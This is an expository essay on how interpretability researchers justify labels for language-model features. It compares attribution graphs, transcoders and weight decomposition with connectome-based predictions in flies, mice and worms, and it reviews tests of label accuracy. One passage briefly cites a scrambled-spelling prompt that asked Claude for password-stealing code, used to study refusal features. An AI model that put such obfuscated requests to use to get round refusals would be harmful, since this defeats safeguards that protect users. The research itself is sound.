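One feature fires on line breaks in blocks of computer code. Its main signal comes from attention to nearby code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but the position signals arriving by different routes nearly cancel out, so a label about position would be wrong. The feature receives the signal from nearby code at spaces as well as line breaks, but strong negative weights from the space tokens usually prevent it from firing on spaces. A researcher who looked only for inputs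 that increase the feature's activation would miss why it fires mainly on line breaks.

### What the traces leave out

Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they show what an attention head copied but not why it attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the probable reason a head attended to it, which is that the earlier "Sally" also came after "Aunt". A feature that receives this signal might get the label "Sally" when "the word that followed this one before" would be more accurate.

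In principle, researchers can trace attention to features too. Before the model converts them into attention weights, a head's scores depend on pairs of features, one at each of two tokens:

score = Σ aᵢaₖ × (dᵢ · M dₖ)

The sum is over every feature i at the current token and every feature k at the earlier one, and M is a fixed matrix for that head. (This ignores rescaling and the part of the residual stream that no feature captures.) If 100 features are active at each token, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added explanations of this kind to attribution graphs. Two later methods try to simplify the problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov et al., 2026) splits the space in which a head matches tokens into a few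 interpretable parts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis et al., 2026) traces why each head attends where it does on a particular prompt.

Transcoders also reproduce the model only approximately. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, it chose the same next token as the real model on 50% of test prompts, a fairly hard set that left out prompts with obvious answers. To trace a real prompt, they add the part of each layer's output that the transcoder misses as an "error node", which has no label and no inputs. One prompt, written in scrambled spelling, asked Claude for password-stealing code. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusing the request. Transcoders are likely to do worst on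 unusual inputs like this, which are important in safety work.

Transcoders that approximate a model well might still reach the same result through different steps. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the real model builds up the signal layer by layer, the graph shows the wrong upstream causes.

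### Upstream features need labels too

In the worked example, the largest contribution to the "deception" feature came from a feature labelled "false statements". If that label came from top-activating excerpts and the feature responds to reported speech instead, the calculation is still correct but the explanation of the "deception" feature is wrong. Tracing the "false statements" feature further back only moves the problem to earlier features. If each of three labels in a chain had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three would be right 73% of the time.

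The chain can end at the token embeddings, because nobody has to interpret which token is in the input. For example, the researchers traced the citation feature back to an opening parenthesis, surnames, years and a semicolon, and didn't need excerpts to label any of these. WeightLens also builds its labels from tokens, but it covers only a minority of features in the newer models, and a feature that responds to deception is unlikely to reduce to a short list of tokens. For most such features, researchers have to stop partway along the chain and rely on other evidence for the labels there.

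Ameisen and colleagues do this openly, labelling features in the middle layers from the excerpts that activate them, the words they promote and the features they connect to. This means upstream evidence usually includes some labels that came from top-activating inputs. That isn't necessarily circular, because early features tend to be simpler and a researcher can check their labels separately.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

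Some researchers raise the more basic objection that the model may not use the patterns a sparse autoencoder learns from a layer's activity. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use color and shape separately. An autoencoder could learn the features "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two active for each object, or one feature for each of the four combinations, with only one active for each object. Training favors the combinations because they are sparser. The label "blue square" could then pass every test on new pictures, even though no later layer uses that combination as a unit.

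This objection applies less to transcoders, because they are trained to reproduce what a layer does. But a transcoder could still learn a "blue square" feature whose decoder vector is the sum of the effects of blue and of square. Its connections to later features would be accurate, but the feature would combine two things that the model handles separately.

Another reply is that a warning system doesn't need to use the model's own units. A feature that reliably fires on deception and little else can be useful even if later layers ignore it. This seems right for a label that only describes the inputs that activate the feature. But the feature's reliability doesn't support a claim about how the model deceives, or a prediction of what will happen if someone switches the feature off.

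Weights alone may show that a network separates A from B, but whether this is worrying depends on what A and B are. Unless the weights can be traced directly to tokens, someone has to look at inputs to identify A and B.

### Sparse weights and decomposed parameters

If a model had few connections, a researcher could list all of a unit's causes. Gao and colleagues trained language models with most of their weights set to zero, then isolated the small circuits that perform particular tasks. Sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models had a better trade-off. When Drori repeated the work, the circuits were small and easy to read but could misrepresent what the model computed, so a label based on one could be clear but wrong. Others have trained transcoders with few connections, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This targets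 interference directly and doesn't require retraining the language model.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take an ordinary model and divide its weights instead of its activity. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece measures how far the input lies along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. It resembles a feature with an encoder vector and a decoder vector, but it is part of the model's own weights rather than a stand-in for them. The aim of training is for only a few pieces to matter on any input, so that the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. An optimizer searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. This strict test helps find inhibition. If one piece adds 3 to an output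 and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a weaker test might count both as unused, even though removing either one alone would change the output.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The pieces it produced were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and less likely to split one concept into several. The method also divided attention layers into parts that span several heads, which could help with the attention problem. To test their understanding, the researchers edited the weights by hand and changed how the model predicts emoticons. The model is very small by current standards, and the pieces still need labels. The researchers judge what a piece means from its connections to other pieces and the dataset examples that activate it.

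## How well wiring diagrams predict what neurons respond to

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses where they connect. Researchers make one by cutting the tissue into thin slices, photographing each slice with an electron microscope, and tracing every neuron from slice to slice. The map shows which neurons connect and at how many synapses, but not what any of them responds to. Neuroscientists have to infer that from the connections, much as a researcher might infer a feature's label from its weights. They can then check the inference by recording from the neuron.

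The best tests come from the fruit fly. Each of its optic lobes, which process vision, has about 40,000 neurons. Researchers have sorted them into more than 200 types, but by 2024 physiologists had recorded the visual responses of fewer than a fifth of these types.

### Predicting orientation tuning from connections

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) chose to predict the function of Dm3, a group of three cell types whose visual responses nobody had reported. In earlier successes of connectomics, such as explaining how flies detect motion, researchers already knew what the circuit did.

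The fly's eye is a hexagonal grid of small lenses, and behind each lens is one Tm1 cell. Earlier recordings had shown that a Tm1 cell responds to a round spot about one lens wide. Tm1 cells are also by far the strongest input to Dm3. For each Dm3 cell, Seung counted the synapses from every Tm1 cell and marked the counts on the grid. If a Dm3 cell simply adds up its inputs, this map is its receptive field:

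response = n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + n₃t₃ + …

Here nₖ is the number of synapses from Tm1 cell k, and tₖ is that cell's activity.

A typical Dm3 cell receives strong input from three Tm1 cells arranged in a row. Suppose each Tm1 cell supplies 10 synapses and has an activity of 1 when a dark line crosses its spot in the visual field. A thin dark line along the row activates all three and produces a response of 30, while a line across the row activates only one and produces a response of 10. Hubel and Wiesel proposed the same arrangement for simple cells in the cat.

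Seung mapped 1,273 Dm3 cells and fitted an ellipse to each map. The ellipses were typically about four times as long as wide, and those of the three Dm3 types lined up with the three main axes of the grid. Three types of TmY cells, which receive input from both Tm1 and Dm3, also had elongated maps, each roughly at right angles to the maps of one Dm3 type. Seung predicted that all six types respond to lines or edges at particular angles and belong to a circuit for recognizing shapes.

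Seung also traced paths from Tm1 to Dm3 with one cell in between. If Tm1 supplied 20% of another cell type's input and that type supplied 5% of Dm3's, the path's strength would be 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. The strongest such paths ran through the other two Dm3 types, which are probably inhibitory, so lines at the wrong angle should suppress a Dm3 cell. Seung calls using these paths a conceptual leap, because synapse counts may not reflect their actual effect.

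The prediction depends on knowing from recordings what Tm1 responds to. Without that, the map would show which cells are connected but not whether any of them respond to lines. Labels derived from a network's weights likewise depend on the labels of upstream features.

### Checking the prediction

For *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (2025), Currier and Clandinin recorded from a wide range of cell types in the fly's visual system and compared the responses with predictions from connectomes. Predictions of orientation tuning were accurate. In their review of the field, *Connectomes* (2026), Kyllmann and Keesey count these recordings as verification of the Dm3 prediction. The prediction's success is impressive because no earlier recordings of Dm3 could have guided Seung to the right answer.

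Simulations also agree with Seung, but they are weaker evidence. Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, modelled all 138,639 neurons in a fly connectome as simple spiking units and stimulated the model with bars at different angles. The Dm3 and TmY cells were tuned to orientation. Across the cells analyzed, a cell's preferred angle differed from the angle of its input map by 13.7° on average, compared with the 45° expected if the angles were unrelated. But the simulation and the maps use the same connections, so their agreement mainly shows that the rest of the modelled network doesn't override the direct inputs.

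The simulation also produced some doubtful results. Most T4 and T5 cells hardly fired, probably because the bars didn't move, though these cells are known from recordings to be tuned to orientation. Two types of photoreceptor known for detecting color seemed to prefer certain orientations because of a feedback loop with another cell type. That would be surprising for a photoreceptor and needs to be confirmed by recording from these cells.

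A Princeton senior thesis, *Connectomic Modeling of Orientation Selectivity in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026), describes a smaller model containing the six cell types and their Tm1 input. All six types were tuned to orientation, with preferred angles about 30° apart. The modelled Dm3 responses closely resembled those Heng Wu of the Clark Lab had recorded in living flies. Removing and strengthening connections in the model showed that the tuning came from both the layout of the Tm1 inputs and inhibition between the cells. For example, Dm3 cells sharpened the tuning of TmY cells by inhibiting other Dm3 cells that would otherwise have inhibited the TmY cells. A map of direct inputs can therefore give the right label while leaving out part of what causes the tuning.

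### A prediction several steps from the eye

Ring neurons, which help the fly keep track of its heading, receive visual information through a longer path. In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) traced this path from the eye and predicted the receptive fields of several types of ring neuron.

The path to a type of neuron called ER4d starts with cells that each take input from about 30 to 40 columns of the eye. The next cell combines signals from many of these cells, at the same horizontal position but different heights, and passes them to ER4d. An ER4d neuron should therefore respond to a tall, narrow region. The path to another type, ER2, preserves more information about height.

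The team imaged the neurons in living flies and found receptive fields about 76° high and 31° wide for ER4d, and 59° high and 30° wide for ER2. These shapes fit the predictions. The test was less demanding than the one for Dm3, because earlier work had already suggested that ER4d carries information about vertical stripes. Garner and colleagues also confirmed only some of their predictions by recording.

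### Adding an assumption about the task

Orientation tuning depends largely on where a cell's inputs come from. Motion detection also depends on timing, because a cell has to compare neighboring points at slightly different moments. A connectome doesn't show how quickly each cell responds.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, filled this gap by assuming that the circuit's task is to detect motion. They built an artificial network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as in the fly. They used gene expression data to infer which connections excite and which inhibit. This left 734 unknown numbers, which set each cell type's speed and resting voltage and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. They set these by training the network to estimate motion in film clips,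 without using any recordings of neural activity.

They trained 50 versions of the model and compared predictions from the ten that performed the task best with measurements from 26 published studies. The median prediction of whether a cell type prefers light or dark was correct for all 32 types where the preference was known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells are selective for the direction of motion and that the cells providing their input are not.

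Lappalainen and colleagues tested what the task contributed by keeping the connections and replacing the trained values with random ones. The networks still predicted preferences for light or dark accurately, but they predicted direction tuning poorly. This is probably because a preference for light or dark depends mostly on which connections in the path from the eye are inhibitory, which the model was given from the start. For example, two inhibitory steps in a row have a net excitatory effect, whatever their exact strength. Direction tuning also depends on how quickly the neurons respond, and those speeds were now random.

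Networks built using only which cell types connect, not where on the grid they connect, predicted activity poorly even after training on the task. Looking at each cell's direct inputs was also a poor substitute for running the network. A direction-selective cell needs lopsided input from several columns, and 19 cell types receive it, but the trained models predicted that only 12 of them are selective.

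The predictions therefore come from the wiring plus an assumption about what the circuit does. Motion was a safe assumption for this part of the fly's brain because physiologists had studied it for decades. For a little-known circuit, a wrong assumption could produce detailed but incorrect predictions.

Training a network on the right task also doesn't determine how its circuit works. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) switched off parts of the same 50 networks. Without output from T4 and T5, 40 of the networks could handle at most two of eight test clips, while the other ten could handle more. Dhawan also searched each network for a small group of cell types that could produce normal tuning in T4 and T5, and found one in only 25. A researcher who studied a single network might reach conclusions about the mechanism that don't hold in the others, or in the fly.

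The networks also failed to reproduce a known illusion. Flies turn when they see certain stationary patterns with brightness gradients, and the response is much weaker when T4 and T5 are silenced. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 versions would detect motion in the same direction as the fly. Only three did for each of the two forms of the pattern, and none did for both.

Dhawan cites a 2025 study by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, who found that connections alone often don't determine a network's activity, but that adding recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can. The number of neurons needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network.

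Errors in the connectome add further uncertainty. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that differences between reconstructions are about as large as differences between individual flies, which is a problem for any comparison between animals. Reconstruction differences also break trained models of the circuit, according to the paper.

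### Why angle is easier to predict than size

Currier and Clandinin found that connectomes predicted orientation tuning well but receptive-field size surprisingly badly. In a 2025 conference abstract on the same project, *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics*, Currier adds that connectomes also predicted direction selectivity and color preference. But the area covered by a neuron's branches did not predict the size of its receptive field. According to Yongqi Li's 2025 summary of the paper, the correlation was only 0.19, so branch area accounts for about 4% of the variation in field size.

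(The number of cell types differs between versions of the study. The preprint gives 91, and the abstract published with the data gives 43. Li's summary suggests that the team recorded 91 types and used 43 of them to compare strong and weak inputs.)

Currier also reports that weighting a neuron's inputs by their number of synapses and adding them up, as Seung did, described its responses poorly. A simple example shows how the same assumption could still give the right orientations. Suppose a cell receives 6, 8, 10, 8 and 6 synapses from five columns in a row. If each input's effect is proportional to its number of synapses, all five columns have at least half the effect of the strongest one. If the effect grows with the square of that number, the effects are 36, 64, 100, 64 and 36, and only the middle three columns reach half, so the receptive field is shorter but lies at the same angle.

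The reliability of a prediction therefore depends on the property being predicted. The same probably applies to neural network features. An upstream trace could correctly identify false statements as a cause of a "deception" feature but give a poor estimate of how wide a range of false statements activates it.

Currier also found that neurons that responded alike tended to have similar connections, but neurons with similar connections did not reliably respond alike. Suppose, for example, that 100 pairs of cell types have similar wiring and 10 of these pairs also respond alike, while no other pairs do. Similar responses would then always predict similar wiring, but similar wiring would correctly predict similar responses only 10% of the time. Two neural network features with nearly the same upstream causes may likewise need different labels.

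### Whether a few strong inputs determine the response

A wiring diagram would be much easier to interpret if a neuron's strongest inputs explained most of its behavior. In the fly, they seem to have a large influence. Currier and Clandinin found that a neuron's strong inputs respond more alike than chance would predict and affect the neuron disproportionately. In Li's summary, a strong connection supplies at least 5% of a neuron's input, and only about a tenth of connections qualify. A model based on strong inputs did better than a sum of all inputs for 28 of 43 cell types, so strong inputs are a useful guide, but with many exceptions.

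Experiments on the mouse visual cortex support the same conclusion. In 2015 Lee Cossell and colleagues recorded the visual responses of neighboring neurons, then measured the connections between them. The few strong connections joined neurons with similar responses and supplied most of the excitation that each neuron received from its neighbors.

Benjamin Scholl and colleagues reached a different conclusion in ferrets in 2021. They recorded the activity of individual synapses on neurons in the primary visual cortex, then used an electron microscope to measure the size of the same synapses, which indicates their strength. They found no evidence that strong synapses had a dominant role in the neurons' selectivity, which seemed to depend on how many synapses, strong or weak, a stimulus activated.

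The two cortical studies differ in species and method. The mouse experiment covered only connections between nearby cells, while the ferret experiment sampled synapses from any source. So both results could be correct, and neither supports a general rule that the largest inputs are enough to predict what a neuron responds to.

Shortening a list of upstream causes can remove much of the signal if many small contributions are left out. Suppose a feature receives three contributions of 2 and sixty contributions of 0.2. The large ones add up to 6 and the small ones to 12. A label based on the top three would ignore two thirds of the signal, and if the small contributions had a common theme, the label would leave it out. Attribution graphs that omit minor nodes carry this risk, although researchers can measure how much of the signal they have removed.

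### Similar neurons connect more often

The largest study of wiring and responses in a mammal used the MICrONS dataset, which combines recordings from a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex with a wiring diagram of the same tissue. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, both within and between layers and visual areas. This pattern also holds for feedback connections, which run from later visual areas to earlier ones.

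The researchers used a digital twin to separate what each neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. After they accounted for how close the cells' branches were to each other, similarity in what the neurons responded to still predicted connections, but similarity in where they responded did not.

Even if this rule is well established across the cortex, it may be of little help in labelling a particular neuron unless a researcher knows the responses of many of its inputs. Suppose neurons prefer one of six angles, all equally common, and are 1.5 times as likely to receive input from neurons that share their preference. About 23% of a neuron's inputs then prefer the same angle as it does, compared with 15% for each of the other angles. With 1,000 known inputs, the expected numbers are about 231 and 154, so the correct angle would stand out. With 20 known inputs, they are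 about 4.6 and 3.1, and a wrong angle could easily come out ahead by chance.

### Signals outside the wiring

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be an easy case, because it has only 302 neurons and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the worm's anatomy.

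Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without a synapse. Randi and colleagues showed this with mutant worms in which some of this signalling didn't work. A neuron can therefore influence another even if the diagram shows no connection between them. Some connections in the diagram may also have little effect under the conditions of the experiment.

The Transmitter describes two preprints reporting that the worm's synaptic connectome can still predict neural activity, although it looks little like a map of how activity in different neurons is related. Activity depends on many routes through the wiring at once, so two neurons may have closely related activity without being directly connected.

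Kyllmann and Keesey list other things a connectome leaves out, including direct electrical coupling between cells, changes in synapses over time, and the animal's physiological state. The number of synapses also isn't a direct measure of an effect's strength. Predictions of orientation work surprisingly well given these omissions.

### A microprocessor with a complete wiring diagram

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked what neuroscientists' methods would reveal about a system when no information about it was missing. They simulated the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor with 3,510 transistors, while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record or disable any transistor.

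The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, so they seemed to have a preferred brightness. Disabling certain other transistors stopped one game but not the other two. These transistors all perform basic operations that the games use differently, so it would be wrong to label them "brightness transistors" or "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Jonas and Kording also used an algorithm to sort transistors into types by their connections, but the types didn't explain how the chip carries out instructions.

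Kyllmann and Keesey cite this study in arguing that nobody could reverse-engineer a microprocessor without its wiring diagram. That seems right, but Jonas and Kording had the diagram and their analyses still fell far short of an explanation. They lacked intermediate concepts, such as registers and adders, for describing groups of transistors by what they do together.

The comparison is limited because a microprocessor's individual transistors, which are designed to run any program, have little to do with the content of a particular game. A trained network's weights were adjusted for its task, so its neurons are more likely to correspond to something in the input. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that an exact wiring diagram leads directly to correct labels.

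### What changes in an artificial network

Most of the information missing from a connectome is available for a language model:

| Question | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Does a connection excite or inhibit, and how strongly? | Partly known from synapse counts and gene expression | Known exactly |
| How quickly does each unit respond? | Usually unknown | Not relevant, because the order of the calculation is fixed |
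| Do signals travel outside the diagram? | Yes | No |
| Is the diagram accurate? | It contains tracing errors | Yes for the model's own weights, but only approximately for a transcoder |
| What do the upstream units respond to? | Known for some cells | Known for tokens, uncertain for most features |

A researcher also doesn't have to fill in missing values by guessing the model's task, as Lappalainen and colleagues did, because training has already set every weight. Anyone with access to the model can run it on new text, so no feature has to remain unrecorded as Dm3 was. Weights are most useful for suggesting untried inputs, such as ones that should suppress a feature.

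The problem in the last row of the table is harder. Seung's method worked because each Tm1 cell corresponds to one known point in the visual field, so a list of connections was also a map of those points. In a language model, only the earliest features are linked to individual tokens in a comparable way.

A language model also has no single fixed wiring diagram, because its attention weights change with the input. The chemical signals in the worm have a somewhat similar effect, but researchers can measure attention weights exactly.

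The number of connections may be the largest remaining obstacle. In Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly, each neuron receives input from an average of about 33 others, and fewer than 0.1% of possible connections exist. The team found that predicting activity from wiring is more likely to succeed when connections are sparse. A neuroscientist who finds no synapse from one cell to another can rule out that direct route of influence. Researchers can rule out very few routes in a transcoder, because almost every earlier feature has a nonzero weight to every later one, if only through interference.

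## Testing a label with new inputs and interventions

A researcher tests a label by using it to predict what the feature will do on inputs that weren't used to write the label. The test is the same whether the label came from top-activating inputs, attributions or weights.

Suppose again that a feature labelled "deception" responds only to the word "secretly". Four kinds of new input would expose the mistake.

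| Test | Example | What the label predicts | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input that fits | "He sold her the car and hid the crash report" | Fires | Stays silent |
| Near miss | "She secretly hoped for rain" | Stays silent | Fires |
| Paraphrase | "The firm secretly paid the inspector" becomes "The firm bribed the inspector behind everyone's back" | Keeps firing | Stops firing |
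| Minimal edit | "He secretly copied her keys" becomes "He secretly admired her keys" | Stops firing | Keeps firing |

The tests have to suit the label. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature for a particular word doesn't need to stay active when that word is replaced. The failed paraphrase in the table is therefore evidence against the label "deception" but for the label "the word 'secretly'".

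A fifth test changes the feature's own activation and measures the effect on the model's output. A label that passes the other four tests can still be wrong about this effect.

### An early audit of GPT-4's labels

In 2023 Huang and colleagues used new inputs and interventions to test the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of these sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged that 50% of these passages fitted the label. They call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the definitions given earlier, because they score the label as a predictor of the neuron's activation.

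A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence containing "Wednesday" but not on one containing "Thursday", and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia. Labels with higher automatic scores did no better in these tests (the correlation was −0.1), but every label in the sample scored at least 0.8, so the scores varied little.

Some labels were too vague to test properly. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". Similarly, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

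For the interventions, the researchers replaced neurons' activations with those from a different input, such as a prompt about another year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They chose the neurons at random, by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept, or by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test prompts.

Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where the labels helped somewhat. Choosing by activations worked far better, so some neurons did carry the concepts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect.

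Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. This is weak evidence against any particular label, because other neurons may carry the same information.

Since then, researchers have begun labelling sparse autoencoder features, which are usually easier to label than neurons, and using stronger models to write and check the labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer methods that revise a label after finding counterexamples, and others that check whether the label also fits unrelated features. For image features, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6-Terra predicts which of two images activates a feature more. The test gives the model the images that activate the feature least, along with versions of the top images in which the feature has been turned up or down, neither of which a list of top-activating images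 includes.

### Features that seemed to detect reasoning

A harder set of tests appeared in 2026. Earlier studies had labelled some features "reasoning" because they fired more on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three conditions:

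- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- Its activation stays roughly the same when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the reasoning.

To find candidates, they compared excerpts from two collections of worked reasoning with excerpts from general web text. For each feature, they took its highest activation in every 64-token excerpt and calculated Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

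d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / standard deviation within the groups

They kept the 100 features with the highest d for each combination of layer and reasoning collection. With seven layers across three models and two collections, this gave 14 sets of candidates, whose average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. By this measure, the features distinguished reasoning text from other text fairly well.

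The second condition was harder to meet. The researchers found the tokens that activated each feature most in reasoning text and inserted three of them into ordinary text, at the start, spread throughout, or in place of random words. They also tried short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They then calculated d again, comparing activations on the altered and unaltered text, and classified each feature by its largest effect. For example, if the average activation rose from 1 to 5 and the standard deviation was 5, d would be 0.8, which counts as large.

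The table adds up the results for the 14 sets, counting a feature twice if it was a candidate for both collections.

| Effect of inserting tokens | d | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 364 | 26% |

Depending on the set, between 45% and 90% of features showed at least a small effect. The small effects are weak evidence against a "reasoning" label, because a feature could respond slightly to "therefore" and mainly to reasoning. Taking the largest of several results also makes small effects easier to find. The large effects are stronger evidence, since a few words in unrelated text were enough to produce them.

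The researchers then took up to 20 of the remaining features from each set, 248 in total, and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. Gemini read the tokens and excerpts that activated a feature most and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of text:

- Text that fits the proposed pattern but contains no reasoning. This counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the highest activation on the original reasoning excerpts.
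- Paraphrases of those excerpts that keep the reasoning. These counted against the feature if the activation fell below 5% of that highest value.

Gemini had up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini was highly confident of this for 236 of them. Many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". The researchers tested another 117 features from three other models in the same way, and none qualified.

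This is strong evidence that firing more on reasoning text isn't enough to justify labelling a feature "reasoning", but weaker evidence that no reasoning feature exists. Ten rounds of deliberate searching might turn up exceptions to almost any label, and there is no known reasoning feature to show that one could pass. Three counterexamples also don't show how often the label would be wrong on ordinary text. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, information about reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case testing them one at a time would miss it.

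They also explain why an autoencoder might favor verbal cues. Suppose a layer's activity on reasoning text has two parts. A cue such as "wait" always lies along one direction, while the reasoning varies from text to text and is spread over 100 directions. In their simplified model, the autoencoder's penalty on activations shrinks every component by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero.

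If that amount is 0.5 and each part has a total size of 3, the cue shrinks from 3 to 2.5. The reasoning components are typically about 0.3 each, so most of them disappear. Measured by squared size, the autoencoder keeps 69% of the cue and about 3% of the reasoning. Because the model treats reasoning as random variation, it illustrates how the problem could arise but doesn't prove that it does.

Finally, the researchers amplified three of the top candidates, one at a time, while Gemma 3 12B answered questions. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 38% to 14%, 20% or 33%, depending on the feature. We can infer little about reasoning from these drops, because the edit may simply have disrupted the model. It added twice the feature's highest activation, and 14% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

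### Edge detectors in a network that never saw an edge

Meeting all three conditions would show only that a feature responds to reasoning in a text. The model might use the feature to reason, to choose a formal tone, or for nothing. Tracing the feature's upstream causes would not show which, because they explain only why it fires.

A small network from the 1980s shows how misleading this can be. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained it to work out a surface's curvature from its shading. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) describe the network in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*. It had 122 input units modeled on cells early in the visual system, 27 middle units, and 24 output units for the direction and amount of curvature. They trained it on 2,000 images of smoothly curved surfaces until its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct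 values.

Most of the middle units developed receptive fields like those of V1 cells, which are commonly called edge or bar detectors. But the researchers had deliberately left sharp boundaries out of the images, so the network could not have learned to use these units to find edges. The units' connections to the output layer showed that some provided information about the direction in which the surface curved most, and others indicated whether it was convex or concave.

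In a network this simple, a unit's incoming weights also map its receptive field, so the researchers knew both what activated each unit and all of its upstream causes. But they could not have worked out a unit's role from these without looking at its projective field, meaning its effects on later units.

The experiment shows that the responses of real V1 cells to bars don't settle whether those cells measure curvature. The output connections were unusually easy to interpret because the researchers had decided in advance what each output unit meant. In a language model, the only outputs with a known meaning are the scores for the next token.

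### Labels based on outputs

Those scores can still provide a label. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two methods in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's decoder vector by the model's final matrix to find the tokens whose scores the feature would raise or lower most. Token change amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini writes a label from the list of tokens.

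In one example, a feature fires on phrases about bidding and competition. Its top-activating inputs suggest the label "bidding and offers", while its output tokens suggest "war". The two labels fit together because the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war".

The researchers tested each label in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model being studied continued open-ended prompts while the researchers changed the activation of the labelled feature or of one of two random features. Gemini then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

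The table gives the percentage of labels that passed. The first two models' features come from autoencoders on the residual stream, and the last column covers MLP neurons.

| Evidence for the label | Gemma 2 2B features: input / output | Llama 3.1 8B features: input / output | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating inputs | 57 / 49 | 30 / 72 | 86 / 37 |
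| Vocabulary projection | 50 / 57 | 18 / 64 | 71 / 46 |
| Token change | 45 / 55 | 21 / 72 | 74 / 44 |
| All three, given to one explainer | 67 / 65 | 36 / 71 | 86 / 42 |
| The three labels joined together | 58 / 67 | 29 / 75 | 85 / 45 |

Labels from top-activating inputs did best among the single methods on the input test. Output-based labels usually did better on the output test. The exception was the Llama features, where labels from top-activating inputs did as well as those from token change. Combining the evidence helped most for Gemma, where it raised both scores by at least ten points over top-activating inputs alone.

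The input scores for features and neurons aren't comparable because their chance levels differ. A sparse feature often doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences, which counts as a failure, so even a score of 30% may be well above chance. Neurons are active on most text, and a random label would pass about half the time.

The output test may also favor output-based labels, because it changes the feature's activation much as the token-change method does. Even so, the best score for neurons was only 46%.

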